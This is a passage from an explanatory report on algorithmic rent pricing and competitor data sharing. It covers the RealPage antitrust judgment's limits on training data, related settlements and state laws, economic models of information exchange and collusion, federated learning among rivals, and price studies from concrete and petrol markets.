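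The judgment also restricts training data, because the runtime ban would achieve little if RealPage could train on any data. A company that retrained its model every night on River's latest leases could have River's rents in the weights by morning, and Park's recommendation would then depend on those rents without the software looking up River's records.

### What RealPage may train on

Rivals' non-public data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from an active lease. For example, if a tenant signs a 15-month lease on 1 March 2025, the record is a year old on 1 March 2026 but can't be used until the lease expires at the end of May.

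RealPage can check the end date of every lease, or it can train on a backup of its database that is at least 16 months old when it puts the model into use. The judgment treats every lease in such a backup as expired. The Department chose 16 months because, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 12 months is the most common lease length and only about 7% of leases are longer. A two-year lease in the backup could still be in effect, but the cut-off excludes nearly all current rents without requiring RealPage to check every record.

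Rent data face a further limit. AI Revenue Management uses three models:

- AI Demand estimates how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a flat.
- AI Supply I estimates how likely a current tenant is to renew before the landlord has approved a renewal rent.
- AI Supply II makes the same estimate once the landlord has approved one.

AI Supply II is the only model RealPage may train on rivals' rents, and those rents must be old enough. The Department allowed this because that model depends on renewal offers, which are private by nature. RealPage may not use rivals' rents to calculate a market rent or to rank a building against its competitors.

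The exception is more important than it looks because it still lets landlords learn from one another's prices, although the judgment limits how recent and how local the data can be. Suppose AI Supply II estimates that 60% of tenants in a state renew after a 3% rent increase and 50% after an 8% increase. Those figures would help a landlord decide what increase to offer, and they come from the past experience of competing landlords.

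The three existing models may identify geographic effects no finer than a state, while any other model trained on rivals' non-public data may identify only nationwide effects. The Department reasoned that states tend to be larger than the largest local rental market in its complaint, so a statewide pattern would reveal little about Park's neighbourhood. But the judgment counts the District of Columbia as a state, so a "statewide" effect there would cover one city.

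These rules partly address Mekki's 2023 argument that algorithms can extract a competitor's strategy from old data. The Department allows old data, but without much of the detail that would tie a pattern to a particular competitor. The judgment does not similarly limit data on a building's other features, such as its size or age, unless they reveal its location.

Finally, RealPage must retrain its models where necessary so that all of them are trained only on permitted data. It had 180 days from the court's initial order to do this. Deleting the prohibited records would not have been enough, because the old weights would still have reflected them.

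### The ban on a shared curve

A new building has no history from which the software could estimate how demand changes with rent. RealPage can instead use a synthetic curve, which the judgment defines as a demand or supply curve made without landlords' transaction records or non-public data "of any kind". But RealPage may not use the same synthetic curve for buildings with different owners in the same metropolitan area. The Department described this restriction as a way to prevent "a meaningful means of pricing alignment".

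Suppose Park and River are both new, and the curve predicts that a building that raises its rent from $2,000 to $2,100 will lose 3% of its applicants. If Park alone charged $2,100, it might lose 20%, because applicants could cross the road to River, and Park's landlord would soon see that the curve was wrong. But if both landlords follow the curve and charge $2,100, applicants have no cheaper building nearby, so each building may lose only about 3%, as the curve predicted.

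Neither landlord has learned a secret, so encryption would not solve the problem. The clause targets common logic and is the judgment's clearest support for the idea that rivals can align their conduct through a shared tool even when all their data stay private. The cement makers would face this risk if each firm combined a common demand forecast with its usual market share.

The Department applied the idea narrowly. Competing landlords may still use the same three trained models, whose outputs vary with each building's own data. A synthetic curve replaces that data, so two new buildings that share a curve have much less to make their recommendations differ.

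### Whether weights are a form of data

RealPage may not share competitors' non-public data with landlords through its pricing software "regardless of form, aggregation, anonymization, or age". This wording rules out most of the defences firms raised in the older information-exchange cases. An anonymous average of three-year-old rents would still be covered. A trained model is also made from the data, but the judgment does not settle whether its weights count as a "form" of that data.

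The judgment's limits on using rivals' data probably do not cover model weights in general. The judgment lets RealPage train on old data from competitors, and the rents RealPage recommends then depend partly on the resulting weights. If all those weights counted as rivals' data, RealPage would violate one paragraph of the judgment every time a landlord used a product that another paragraph allows. In addition, the definition of competitively sensitive information covers only facts about particular properties, and a weight that applies to all of Texas is not about any one property.

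A weight that reflects a single property is harder to excuse. If a model has a separate weight for buildings with a rooftop pool, and River House has the only one in the state, the weight is in effect a summary of River's records, and "regardless of form" describes it well. The 12-month rule would not help RealPage either, because it permits training on old data, and the ban on disclosure has no general exception for old data.

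Other parts of the case give some support to this stricter reading. The complaint, reprinted in the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment and Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), described training as drawing "learned parameters", another name for weights, from landlords' non-public data. The order to retrain also implies that a model can retain the effects of data it should not have used. The judgment requires courts to interpret its terms in light of the purposes of competition law, which would favour a landlord's competitors if someone recovered their records.

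The question may never arise for RealPage, because its customers need only a price, not the model's weights. But in federated learning, every participant normally receives the weights. A court that applied similar wording to Ash, Beck and Cole would have to find out what Ash could recover about Cole's deliveries from the weights it holds.

### Meetings, software features and the monitor

RealPage may not discuss pricing strategies at its user meetings, or market trends based on non-public data. It may discuss how its products work and any technical problems. Its antitrust compliance officer must attend each meeting or send someone trained in antitrust law, and must report any forbidden discussion to the government within 30 days, with the participants' names and copies of documents and chats. A training consortium could copy these rules almost unchanged. They would let Beck's engineer explain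 a fault in the data format at a meeting, but not report that a kiln will be down until September.

The judgment also changes features that made it harder for landlords to depart from recommended rents. RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting them or obstruct landlords who refuse. Landlords who let the software accept prices automatically must set their own limits. If the software can exceed the price ceiling by some percentage, it must be able to go below the floor by the same percentage.

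A monitor selected by the Department and approved by the court checks compliance at RealPage's expense. The monitor can inspect the software's code and obtain documents on how RealPage trains its models and how the software produces prices. This is more useful than the promise of an independent intermediary because someone outside the company can look at the training data. But the monitor's reports go to the government and are normally confidential, so other companies will not learn from them which uses of weights are allowed.

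The monitor serves for three years, which the Department can extend by up to 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years, although the Department can end it after four. The government can also return to court for stronger terms within five years of the judgment's entry if it concludes that the judgment has not repaired the harm it alleged.

### Objections to the settlement

The Justice Department received eight public comments on the settlement and stood by it in its *Response to Public Comments* (8 May 2026). The American Antitrust Institute had sent one of the most detailed criticisms in February.

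The judgment defines "Subject Property" as a property for which the software recommends a price, which can be read in two ways. If the term means only the building that the software is pricing at that moment, the software can't use River's data when it prices Park. If it means every building that uses the software, both Park and River are subject properties, and the runtime ban might protect only landlords who are not customers. The Institute itself thought the first reading more likely. The Department's impact statement supports that reading, since it describes each recommendation as limited to the owner's own non-public data and public information. The judgment also lets a court enforce a clause that is unclear on its face if the court can find a specific and reasonably detailed meaning in it.

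The Institute also objected to an exception for "Owner Inputted Data", meaning facts about a competing building that a landlord enters itself. It understood the settlement to allow these facts both in training and at runtime. The text allows them only at runtime. It bans them from training even when they are old, although it makes an exception for other old data. Park's manager could therefore phone River, learn which leases will end in June, and type the answer into the software. RealPage could not pass the information on to other landlords, but it could use it for Park's recommendation. The call itself might be illegal, but someone would first have to discover it.

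Common pricing rules are a more difficult problem. The Institute imagined RealPage using only public data to recommend a 20% increase to every landlord in an area. Each landlord, knowing that its competitors had probably received the same advice, could reject it and still safely raise rents by 10%. The ban on rewards and penalties does little about this. The government's own complaint alleged that recommendations affect rents even when landlords do not accept them. The ban on shared synthetic curves addresses one version of the problem, but no clause forbids RealPage from recommending high rents to everyone.

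Public data could also make up for some of what the judgment removes. RealPage may still train on current, local public figures, such as advertised rents, and combine them with year-old, state-level private data. The Institute suspected that this was why RealPage accepted the limits. But any landlord could use the same public figures, so banning RealPage from using them would deny its customers information that every other landlord has. Still, the Norwegian grocery case showed that public prices can help rivals coordinate if someone collects them quickly enough.

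### Approval and the landlords' settlements

The court approved the RealPage judgment in May 2026, and the approval was almost certainly final. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), dated 18 May, used the word "preliminary" in its summary, but Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026) reported a day later that the judge had signed off. The comment period and the government's response were already complete, and federal consent judgments have no preliminary approval stage like the one for class settlements.

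The federal settlement did not end the states' case against RealPage. In September the company argued that the settlement had made their claims moot, and the states urged the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

Several landlords have settled separately. Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 rental units, agreed to terms that are stricter than RealPage's in one respect, but it may still use any product that complies with the RealPage judgment. Otherwise, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Final Judgment* (2026), entered on 2 March, bars Greystar from using pricing software with a model trained on another owner's non-public data, however old, or software that pools non-public data from buildings it manages for different owners.

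The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) with Willow Bridge, filed on 6 July, follows the same pattern. Willow Bridge has its own pricing software and may not train it on other companies' non-public data, or pool rents, discounts and occupancy figures from buildings with different owners. It too may use a product that meets RealPage's terms. The Department filed a proposed judgment with Pinnacle on 4 September, having already proposed judgments with Cortland and LivCor.

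States and renters have also recovered money. Greystar agreed to pay nine states $7 million, Courthouse News reported, and LivCor settled with nine states for the same amount, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). A federal judge in Tennessee has given final approval to class settlements worth nearly $360 million between renters and dozens of landlords. A legal expert quoted in Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026) said this was "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing.

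None of these settlements creates a rule for other industries. A consent judgment is an agreement between the parties, and this one gives private plaintiffs no presumption that RealPage broke the law. The Department said the judgment's limits came from an "industry- and fact-specific analysis" of rental housing. Other software companies may follow them anyway. The RealPage terms already serve as a standard for vendors that never signed them, because if Greystar wants to use another vendor's product, that vendor must certify that it meets either Greystar's own restrictions or RealPage's.

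### Hotel cases and state laws

Courts have been less receptive when plaintiffs could not show that a pricing tool pooled rivals' confidential data. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests sued casino hotels on the Las Vegas Strip and the company whose software recommended their room rates. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2024. On appeal, the guests argued only that the hotels' separate software licences, taken together, restrained trade. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in August 2025 because the licences left each hotel free to set its own rates, and competitors do not break the law merely by each choosing the same software.

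Guests at Atlantic City casino hotels brought a similar case, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*. A federal judge in New Jersey dismissed it in September 2024, finding that the guests had not adequately alleged that the software combined the hotels' confidential data. The guests appealed to the Third Circuit, and the American Antitrust Institute filed a brief supporting them in January 2025.

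A shared model would be harder to defend than the hotels' software, because its participants combine their data on purpose. The hotel cases would help the cement makers mainly with the second step, the use of a common output. They suggest that a court would need more than a common purchase to find an agreement if each firm had independently bought the same forecast from a vendor that used only public data.

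At least three states have passed laws aimed at shared pricing tools. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers any industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data to recommend or influence a price or commercial term. The law prohibits using one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and it prohibits coercing someone to adopt the algorithm's recommended price. It also makes complaints easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

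New York's law took effect on 15 December 2025 and applies only to rental housing. It forbids landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that collects prices or lease data from several owners, processes them and recommends terms. The law expressly counts training an algorithm as processing, and it covers historical as well as current data. RealPage sued in November 2025 to overturn the law, arguing that it restricts speech. Connecticut also banned algorithmic rent-setting software in a November 2025 housing act (House Bill 8002), effective 1 January 2026.

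| Rule | Who must follow it | Training on rivals' non-public data | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealPage judgment | RealPage | Allowed if the data are at least 12 months old and not from active leases, with limits on rents and location | Approved in May 2026 |
| Greystar judgment | Greystar | Barred at any age, unless the product meets RealPage's terms | Entered on 2 March 2026 |
| Willow Bridge judgment | Willow Bridge | Barred at any age, unless the product meets RealPage's terms | Proposed on 6 July 2026 |
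| California Assembly Bill 325 | Anyone who uses or distributes a shared pricing tool | Not barred in itself. Conspiracy or coercion makes use of the tool illegal | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York rental law | Residential landlords and their software suppliers | Barred if the software then recommends rents, with no exception for old data | In force since 15 December 2025. RealPage sued to overturn it |

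A product that complies with the RealPage judgment could therefore still be illegal in New York. In California, the cement makers' forecast might count as a common pricing algorithm if the firms used it to decide what to charge, because the definition includes tools that merely influence a price. The forecast would be lawful there unless it was part of a conspiracy or one firm coerced another into following a recommended price.

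## Economic theory of data sharing among competitors

The limits that courts and agencies place on recent, local or firm-specific data rest on assumptions about how firms use information. Economists have modelled this since the 1960s, and their models reach different conclusions. Much of the difference comes from whether firms in the model compete once or repeatedly. In one-shot models, rivals cannot punish a firm for undercutting them, so these models show how shared data affect prices and output when collusion is impossible.

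### When firms meet only once

Suppose two firms make the same product and each chooses how much to produce. The price starts at £100 and falls by £1 for every unit they sell between them. Each firm's cost per unit is either £10 or £40, with equal odds, and each firm knows only its own. A low-cost firm does best by making 32.5 units and a high-cost firm by making 17.5. If the two reveal their costs beforehand, each can adjust its output to the other's cost as well as its own.

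| Costs | Total output if costs stay private | Total output if the firms share costs |
|---|---|---|
| Both £10 | 65 | 60 |
| One £10, one £40 | 50 (32.5 and 17.5) | 50 (40 and 10) |
| Both £40 | 35 | 40 |

Sharing cost data raises each firm's expected profit from about £681 to £750. Part of the gain is real efficiency, because the lower-cost firm makes 80% of the output instead of 65% when costs differ. Buyers lose about 2% of their consumer surplus, the gap between what they were willing to pay and what they do pay. With straight-line demand, that surplus grows with the square of output, so buyers gain more from a glut than they lose from an equally large shortage. Sharing cost data makes both gluts and shortages smaller, which leaves buyers worse off on average.

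Shapiro (1986), in *Exchange of Cost Information in Oligopoly*, proved that when firms choose output and face linear demand, exchanging cost data raises expected profits and total welfare but lowers expected consumer surplus. An agency that considers only harm to buyers would therefore judge the same exchange differently from one that considers total welfare.

Sharing demand data affects buyers differently. If Ash, Beck and Cole choose how much cement to make, a pooled forecast leads them to make more in the months when builders want more, so total output varies more. Buyers gain from this because of the same squared relationship that cost them money in the example above. Kirby (1988), in *Trade associations as information exchange mechanisms*, modelled firms that share demand information only with firms that share in return, as in a training consortium. She found that expected consumer surplus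 always rises when firms share.

Firms that compete on price use the same forecast to charge more when demand is strong. Vives (1984), in *Duopoly information equilibrium*, found that better information raises total welfare when firms choose output and lowers it when they choose prices. In Vives's model, firms with competing products always prefer to share demand data when they set prices and to keep it private when they set output. If Ash tells Beck that demand will be strong and the two compete on price, Beck charges more and some of its customers move to Ash. If they compete on output, Beck makes more cement and pushes the price down.

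By the 1990s the literature looked like a list of special cases. Raith (1996) fitted nearly all of them into one model, and *Information sharing in oligopoly*, by Currarini and Feri, explains the two forces behind his results. A firm always gains, on average, when rivals learn about its own costs or demand. When rivals learn more about their own markets, the firm gains if the firms compete on price and loses if they compete on output.

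Raith also worked out when all $n$ firms in an industry gain from pooling what they know about a common market, such as total demand for cement. They gain if

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta} < \frac{2}{n+1}$$

where $\delta$ measures how fast a firm's profit per unit falls as it expands its own output, and $\varepsilon$ how fast it falls when a rival expands. If the products are identical and each extra unit costs the same to make, the two are equal and the ratio is 1. Three firms need a ratio below 0.5, so Ash, Beck and Cole would lose by pooling demand data, if we treat them as equal in size.

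That result is odd for a project the cement makers are supposed to want. Kirby's paper offers an innocent explanation, that firms gain from sharing if their costs climb steeply as they produce more, as they might in a kiln close to capacity. The firms may instead expect the data to help them collude, a benefit that one-shot models exclude. An agency could reasonably ask a consortium of output-setting firms which explanation applies, but it should not expect the answer to settle the case, because the models also leave out ordinary savings such as fewer kiln restarts.

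Smaller groups of firms can gain from sharing data even when an industry-wide pool would be unprofitable. If all firms' forecasts tend to err in the same direction, two firms that compare theirs learn something about what the other firms will do, and the others learn nothing in return. Currarini and Feri found that such pairs can form even when products are identical.

### How long a delay stops collusion

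When firms compete every month, rivals can respond to a price cut, and the age of the shared data determines how soon. Suppose $n$ equal firms charge the monopoly price and split a monthly profit of $M$. One firm undercuts the others slightly and takes all of $M$. The others find out only from the pooled data, $L$ months later. The price then falls to cost permanently, and no firm earns a profit.

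Economists call this permanent retaliation a grim trigger. Dorner (2021) notes in *Algorithmic collusion* that such punishment also hurts the punishers, so it makes sense only as part of a long-term strategy.

Let $d$ be the monthly discount factor, the value today of £1 that arrives next month. A firm that sticks to the high price earns $M/n$ every month, which is worth $\frac{M}{n(1-d)}$ today. A firm that cheats earns $M$ for $L$ months and then nothing, which is worth $\frac{M(1-d^L)}{1-d}$. Sticking to the price pays at least as well if

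$$d^L \ge 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

With $d = 0.99$, equivalent to an annual interest rate of about 13%, the longest lags at which collusion holds are as follows.

| Equal firms | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 2 | 68 months |
| 3 | 40 months |
| 5 | 22 months |
| 10 | 10 months |

If three firms split £3 million a month from colluding, each firm's share of the future profits is worth £100 million today. Cheating for 12 months is worth only £34 million, so a 12-month data lag, like the one in the RealPage judgment, doesn't stop them from colluding. If ten firms split the same £3 million, each firm's share is worth only £30 million, so cheating is more profitable. A 12-month lag would stop three firms only if they valued £1 a year from now at less than 67p today.

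The example leaves out factors that can lengthen or shorten the lag that collusion can survive. If one firm took the whole market, the others would notice within weeks and would not need pooled data. Cement makers also lack the kilns to supply a whole country, so cheating earns them less than in the example, and they could tolerate a longer lag. Unequal shares shorten the tolerable lag. If Ash, Beck and Cole split the profit 50/30/20, Cole has the most to gain from cheating, and the condition for Cole is $d^L \ge 0.8$. Collusion then fails if the lag exceeds 22 months, instead of 40. A price war that ends after a year also deters cheating less than one that never ends.

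The example also leaves out fines, new entrants, and models that have learned from old prices how a rival still sets its prices. It assumes that the firms have already settled on a price and, most importantly, that the data, when they arrive, prove that somebody cheated.

### Cheating that looks like weak demand

Edward Green and Robert Porter dropped that last assumption in 1984. In their model, each firm chooses its output in secret and sees only the market price, which falls when a rival overproduces or when demand is weak. The firms restrain their output and start a price war of fixed length whenever the price drops below a set trigger. The threat of a price war keeps every firm from overproducing, but weak demand still sometimes sets off a war, and the firms lose money. A shared demand forecast could prevent some of these wars because it helps a firm tell weak demand from cheating, as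 it did for Cole when its May sales fell.

Competition authorities have usually worried less about industry totals than about individual figures, because a total doesn't identify the firm that cheated. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *Information exchange in cartels*, tested that reasoning in the economist George Stigler's model of secret price cuts, in which each firm sees only its own sales. They showed that in some circumstances where collusion is difficult if the firms exchange nothing, publishing their total sales makes nearly perfect collusion possible.

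A firm can respond to cheating on a collusive agreement without knowing who cheated. If its sales fall while total industry sales hold steady, a rival has taken its customers, and a price war would punish that rival along with everyone else. In a survey of models of collusion, *Collusion and Information Exchange*, Awaya (2019) concluded that either individual or aggregate sales data can raise cartel profits above what firms could earn if each saw only its own sales.

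These results describe what patient firms could achieve and don't predict that real firms will achieve it. They do give reason to doubt that a forecast of total demand is harmless just because it contains no single firm's figures. To the extent that the forecast tracks actual sales, it serves the same purpose as the published total.

Price wars may also fail to sustain collusion. In *Collusion under monitoring of sales*, Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) studied markets where sales are public but prices are secret, as in the lysine and vitamins cartels. They found that in a class of markets with similar firms, punishments that fall equally on everyone cannot sustain any collusion, but collusion works if firms that sell more than their quota compensate those that sell less. This result weakens the time-lag example, which relied entirely on a general price war to sustain collusion.

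The citric acid cartel of the early 1990s used such a scheme. Independent Swiss auditors checked the members' reported sales, and a company that exceeded its quota one year had to buy citric acid the next year from companies that had fallen short of theirs. At a meeting in November 1991, the members calculated that one of them had to buy 7,000 tons from another.

Unaudited reports can also help firms collude. The OECD describes a 2022 model by the economist Spector in which reliable sales data arrive late and firms cannot check one another's early reports. The early reports still support collusion because firms notice sooner that market shares have drifted and can shift customers back without a price war. A consortium that circulated quick, unverified sales figures to keep its shared AI model current could help its members collude in the same way.

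### Exchanging prices before the sale

Shared data can also raise prices without monitoring or long-run punishment. Harrington (2022), in *The Anticompetitiveness of a Private Information Exchange of Prices*, asked why competitors swap list prices that customers will not pay. His main case was the European trucks cartel, in which executives met regularly and shared price lists that customers never saw. He has an interest in the question because he worked as an expert for truck buyers who sued.

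His simplest model has two firms and two prices, high and low. With invented profits in millions of pounds, the game looks like this.

| | Rival ends up high | Rival ends up low |
|---|---|---|
| You end up high | 10 | 3 |
| You end up low | 11 | 6 |

Without an exchange, both firms choose the low price because it earns more whatever the rival does. Now suppose each executive chooses an initial price, reveals it to the other, and can then change it at a cost of £2 million. If both have announced high prices, neither undercuts, because doing so gains £1 million and costs £2 million. If one has announced a low price, the other matches it, because matching gains £3 million and costs £2 million. A firm that starts low therefore ends with £6 million, while a firm that starts high ends with £10 million if its rival does the same, so both start high.

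The result depends on the cost of changing course. If it were £0.5 million, both firms would undercut after the exchange and the announcements would be meaningless. If it were £4 million, neither would match a rival's low price, so starting with a low price would be profitable. Harrington argues that a moderate cost is realistic, because an executive who wants to depart from the list price has to persuade a sales department that has its own authority over discounts. In one survey he cites, 61% of firms let salespeople set prices within limits and another 11% let them set any price above cost. Low prices remain a possible outcome of his game, although he also argues that firms that bother to set up an exchange would end up with high prices.

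In 2021 a court in Amsterdam quoted an earlier version of Harrington's paper when it found that the trucks cartel had harmed buyers. Myatt and Ronayne reached the opposite conclusion about sharing list prices. In their 2019 model, firms that know each other's list prices charge less on average. Harrington answers that firms could get the same result by publishing their lists, so the model gives no reason to allow private exchanges.

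His mechanism works only if firms see each other's prices before customers buy. He has proposed banning private communication of prices for future sales. Data on completed sales cannot have this effect, so a model that firms train once on old transactions avoids the problem, but a service that collects their planned prices every week does not.

According to the OECD, a 2026 paper by Harrington shows that prices can rise above the competitive level when one intermediary supplies pricing advice to several rivals, and that the intermediary's own efficiency helps the firms collude. This complicates the usual defence of such services, because evidence that the advice is good does not show that it is harmless.

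### When less information helps a cartel

In several models, more data can hurt a cartel, so an agency can't always weaken one by limiting the data its members share. In *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (2018), Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky studied cartels whose members divide a market by territory. A member that sees only its own territory knows little about when invading a neighbour's would be most profitable, and data on the neighbour's prices and sales would help it choose the moment. They gave conditions under which such a cartel does best by withholding that data from its members.

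Cement suits cartels that divide territory, because it is expensive to haul. If Ash has agreed to sell only in the south and Beck only in the north, Ash could use a forecast for each district to see when selling in the north would be profitable, which makes the agreement harder to sustain. The same forecast would help three firms that sell everywhere monitor one another, so whether it helps collusion depends on how the firms have divided the market.

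Sugaya and Wolitzky suggest that transparency goes together with collusion mainly when business conditions are volatile, according to MIT News (2018). Collusion can be easier in a stable market while extra data make more difference in a volatile one, so this finding is compatible with the OECD's listing of stable demand as a risk factor for information exchange. Their model also weakens a defence that firms under investigation sometimes use, that they shared too little information to have been colluding (Wolitzky, quoted in MIT News, 2018).

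*The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (2026) studies a group of firms that rigged bids for contracts and explains why the member chosen to win would vary its bid at random and hide it from the others. If the others know it will bid £100, any of them can take the contract by bidding £99. If the bid might be anything from £90 to £100, they must bid below £90 to be sure of winning. After fitting their model to the group's bids, the researchers estimated that this secrecy could raise the firms' profits by about 56%.

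Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker applied a similar idea to demand forecasts in *Collusion by Algorithm* (2019). A better forecast lets colluding firms fit the price to demand, but it also lets each firm see when undercutting the others would be most profitable. In some markets the second effect is stronger, and better forecasts lead to lower prices.

Suppose two firms share a market in which half the periods are busy, with a joint profit of £150 million, and half are quiet, with £50 million. Customers will pay the same top price in both. The firms value profit in the next period at 0.55 times profit in the present one, and they answer any undercutting with a permanent price war. If neither can tell which kind of period is coming, undercutting brings in £100 million on average, while keeping to the agreed price is worth £111 million, so collusion holds. With a perfect forecast, a firm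 can take £150 million by undercutting in a busy period, against £136 million for keeping to the agreed price. To sustain collusion, the two would have to lower their price in busy periods until their joint profit in those periods was about £79 million.

An intermediary working for the firms would anticipate this and hide the peaks in demand. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) models an algorithm that observes demand or costs and chooses what to tell competing firms to maximise their collusive profit. Its best policy is "upper censorship", which reveals low values and groups all the high ones together. For example, it might report a demand of 80 exactly but describe both 100 and 120 as "100 or more". The firms then charge one price across the whole upper range, and when demand is actually 100, that price can exceed what a monopolist would charge. Sugaya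 and Wolitzky also find that a more accurate algorithm harms consumers whenever better accuracy would harm them under a monopoly.

Privacy rules tend to overlook how a shared model's design affects competition. Participants in federated learning can run the forecast themselves, so nobody can hide a predicted peak in demand from them. A company that hosts the model and returns only coarse answers could be protecting its customers' secrets, or it could be withholding the information that would tempt them to compete. An investigator would have to find out how the company chose what to withhold.

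### When rivals join, and what they contribute

Before a shared model can affect prices, rivals have to agree to train it. Meng and colleagues, whose finding that the firm with less data always gains came up earlier, also worked out when the firm with more data would agree. In their model, training on more data makes a firm's product better. A firm that held back data would weaken its rival's product but lose on balance because its own would also be worse, so each firm that joins contributes all its data. The project can still fail if a firm decides not to join.

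Let firm 1 have more data than firm 2, with amounts $D_1$ and $D_2$, and let $f$ be the quality that training on a given amount adds. Let $\gamma$ run from 0, when customers don't see the products as alternatives at all, to 1, when they see them as interchangeable. Firm 1 joins only if

$$\frac{f(D_1+D_2) - f(D_2)}{f(D_1+D_2) - f(D_1)} < \frac{2-\gamma^2}{\gamma}$$

The left side compares how much firm 2's product improves with how much firm 1's does. If quality grows with the square root of the data, and firm 1 has 100 units to firm 2's 10, firm 1 joins only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.13. If firm 1 has 30 units to firm 2's 10, the limit rises to about 0.48. For Ash and Cole, whose data are in the proportion 50 to 20, it is about 0.56. One maker's cement is a close substitute for another's, so $\gamma$ would be above that limit and Ash would refuse.

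The model suits cars or fraud detectors better than cement, because a demand forecast doesn't improve the cement. Vives's and Raith's models of demand sharing describe the forecast more closely, and in them, too, firms that set output have a reason not to join the pool.

Firm 2 can sometimes pay firm 1 to join, but only when competition is moderate. If competition is too fierce, firm 2 gains less from firm 1's joining than firm 1 loses. Such a payment resembles the compensation that kept the citric acid cartel together, so a consortium that charges members according to their data would benefit from documenting how it sets the fees.

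Initial product quality does not affect the decision in that model, but it does in the later *Federated learning and information sharing between competitors with different training effectiveness* (Meng, Chen and Zhao, 2025), which lets one firm get more out of training than the other. In the later model, the firms never adopt federated learning when initial quality is high, and they are most likely to adopt it when quality is low, data are scarce and the firms are about equally good at training. The two models are so similar that their sharp disagreement about initial quality means neither is ready to guide policy.

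*Defection-Free Collaboration between Competitors in a Learning System* (Werner, Karimireddy and Jordan, 2024) assumes that two firms sell predictions that differ only in accuracy, and that buyers vary in how much they care about accuracy. Its formulas give the results below for one firm that starts with a quality of 0.8 and another that starts with 0.4. The money figures are in arbitrary units, and the last column is my own measure of consumer surplus, in the same units.

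| Who shares | Quality of the two products | Revenue of the two firms | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.8 and 0.4 | 13.1 and 1.6 | 21 |
| Only the weaker firm | 1.0 and 0.4 | 18.5 and 1.9 | 23 |
| Both, fully | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0 and 0 | 50 |

If both firms share everything, buyers have no reason to prefer either product, so the firms undercut each other until the price reaches zero. Both earn more if only the weaker firm shares, because the products then differ more and the firms compete less on price. Buyers gain from either arrangement, but they gain far more from full sharing, which neither firm would accept.

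Werner and colleagues then designed a training procedure that neither firm would want to leave. The stronger firm learns from both firms' data, while the weaker one may improve in each round only to the point where the stronger one's revenue would start to fall. The researchers present this as a way to get rivals to cooperate, and the weaker firm does end up with a better product. For buyers, it is also an agreement between competitors to limit the quality of one of their products. A real consortium would need legal advice before adopting the rule.

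None of these three models of federated learning includes collusion, since the firms in them don't monitor or punish rivals. Meng and colleagues' finding that consumers gain whenever the project forms therefore holds only if training together doesn't also make it easier to keep prices high. The repeated-competition models cover that risk but don't include training.

The federated models also provide little insight into lying. Meng and colleagues let a firm hold back data but not falsify them, and Werner and colleagues assume that both firms report honestly. But in the second model, the stronger firm's revenue falls as its rival improves, so it has a motive to send its rival false numbers.

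Ordinary federated averaging gives a firm that lies a further advantage. In the cement makers' training round, Cole's true figure for a new house was 15 tonnes and the average was 18.7. If Cole reports 10 instead, the average drops to 17.7, and Ash and Beck use that figure. Cole knows its lie lowered the average by 0.2 × 5 = 1 tonne, so it adds the tonne back and is the only firm with the correct average. Its rivals expect about 5% too little demand from every new house, and if they cut production to match, Cole can supply the shortfall.

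## Price studies and experiments

Economic models disagree about shared data, so evidence from real markets is useful. Economists have studied what happened to prices in several cases where rivals gained or lost access to one another's prices, or began using the same pricing software. The main difficulty in each case is estimating what prices would have been without the change, since they also move with costs and demand.

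### Governments that published rivals' prices

In 1993 Denmark's competition authority tried to make the market for ready-mixed concrete more competitive by publishing the prices each firm actually charged for two grades of concrete in three regions. Until then, sellers had given many builders confidential discounts, and publishing the prices exposed these to rivals. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard found in 1997 that the reported prices rose by 15 to 20% within a year, while Danish consumer prices were rising by about 2% a year.

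The study follows one market before and after publication, with no comparison group. The three economists checked whether a building boom or plants running at full capacity could explain the increase, and concluded that these factors accounted for little of it.

Chile provides a better comparison. In 2012 its government began to require petrol stations to post their prices on a public website, starting in some regions earlier than in others, so Fernando Luco could compare stations already on the website with stations that were not. In a 2019 paper he found that disclosure raised margins, the gap between the pump price and the wholesale cost, by about 9% on average. Margins rose most in areas where few drivers looked up prices, and rose least or fell where many did. Drivers who search a lot may differ in other ways, such as income, so the contrast between areas is weaker evidence than the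 average effect.

Neither case involved a model or a private pool of data. In both, customers could see the same prices as the sellers, which gave them some chance to respond. Builders would not have that chance if only Ash, Beck and Cole could run the forecast.

### Melbourne's petrol platform

Petrol retailers in Melbourne pooled data privately by subscribing to a company called Informed Sources. Every 15 or 30 minutes, each retailer sent the company the price at every one of its stations. In return, each retailer could see all the others' prices, but drivers had no access to the shared data.

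In a talk reported in UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*, the economist David Byrne described how retailers used the platform from 2007 to 2013. At first, they all raised prices every Wednesday and let them fall until the next. Woolworths then began delaying its increases by a few hours, which won it extra customers. The leading retailers, Coles and BP, tolerated short delays but responded to longer ones with price wars. In one, prices stayed below wholesale cost for four weeks. After about five years, the retailers settled on a new pattern in which a few stations changed prices first and the leader waited to see whether rivals would follow. Margins ended up about 30% higher than at the start.

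That 30% is how much the retailers gained while they learned to use the data they could see. It is not an estimate of the platform's effect, because the company was already collecting these prices when the period began. The retailers learned without phone calls. According to Byrne, members of an Australian petrol cartel in the 1990s needed 40 to 45 calls to coordinate a price increase.

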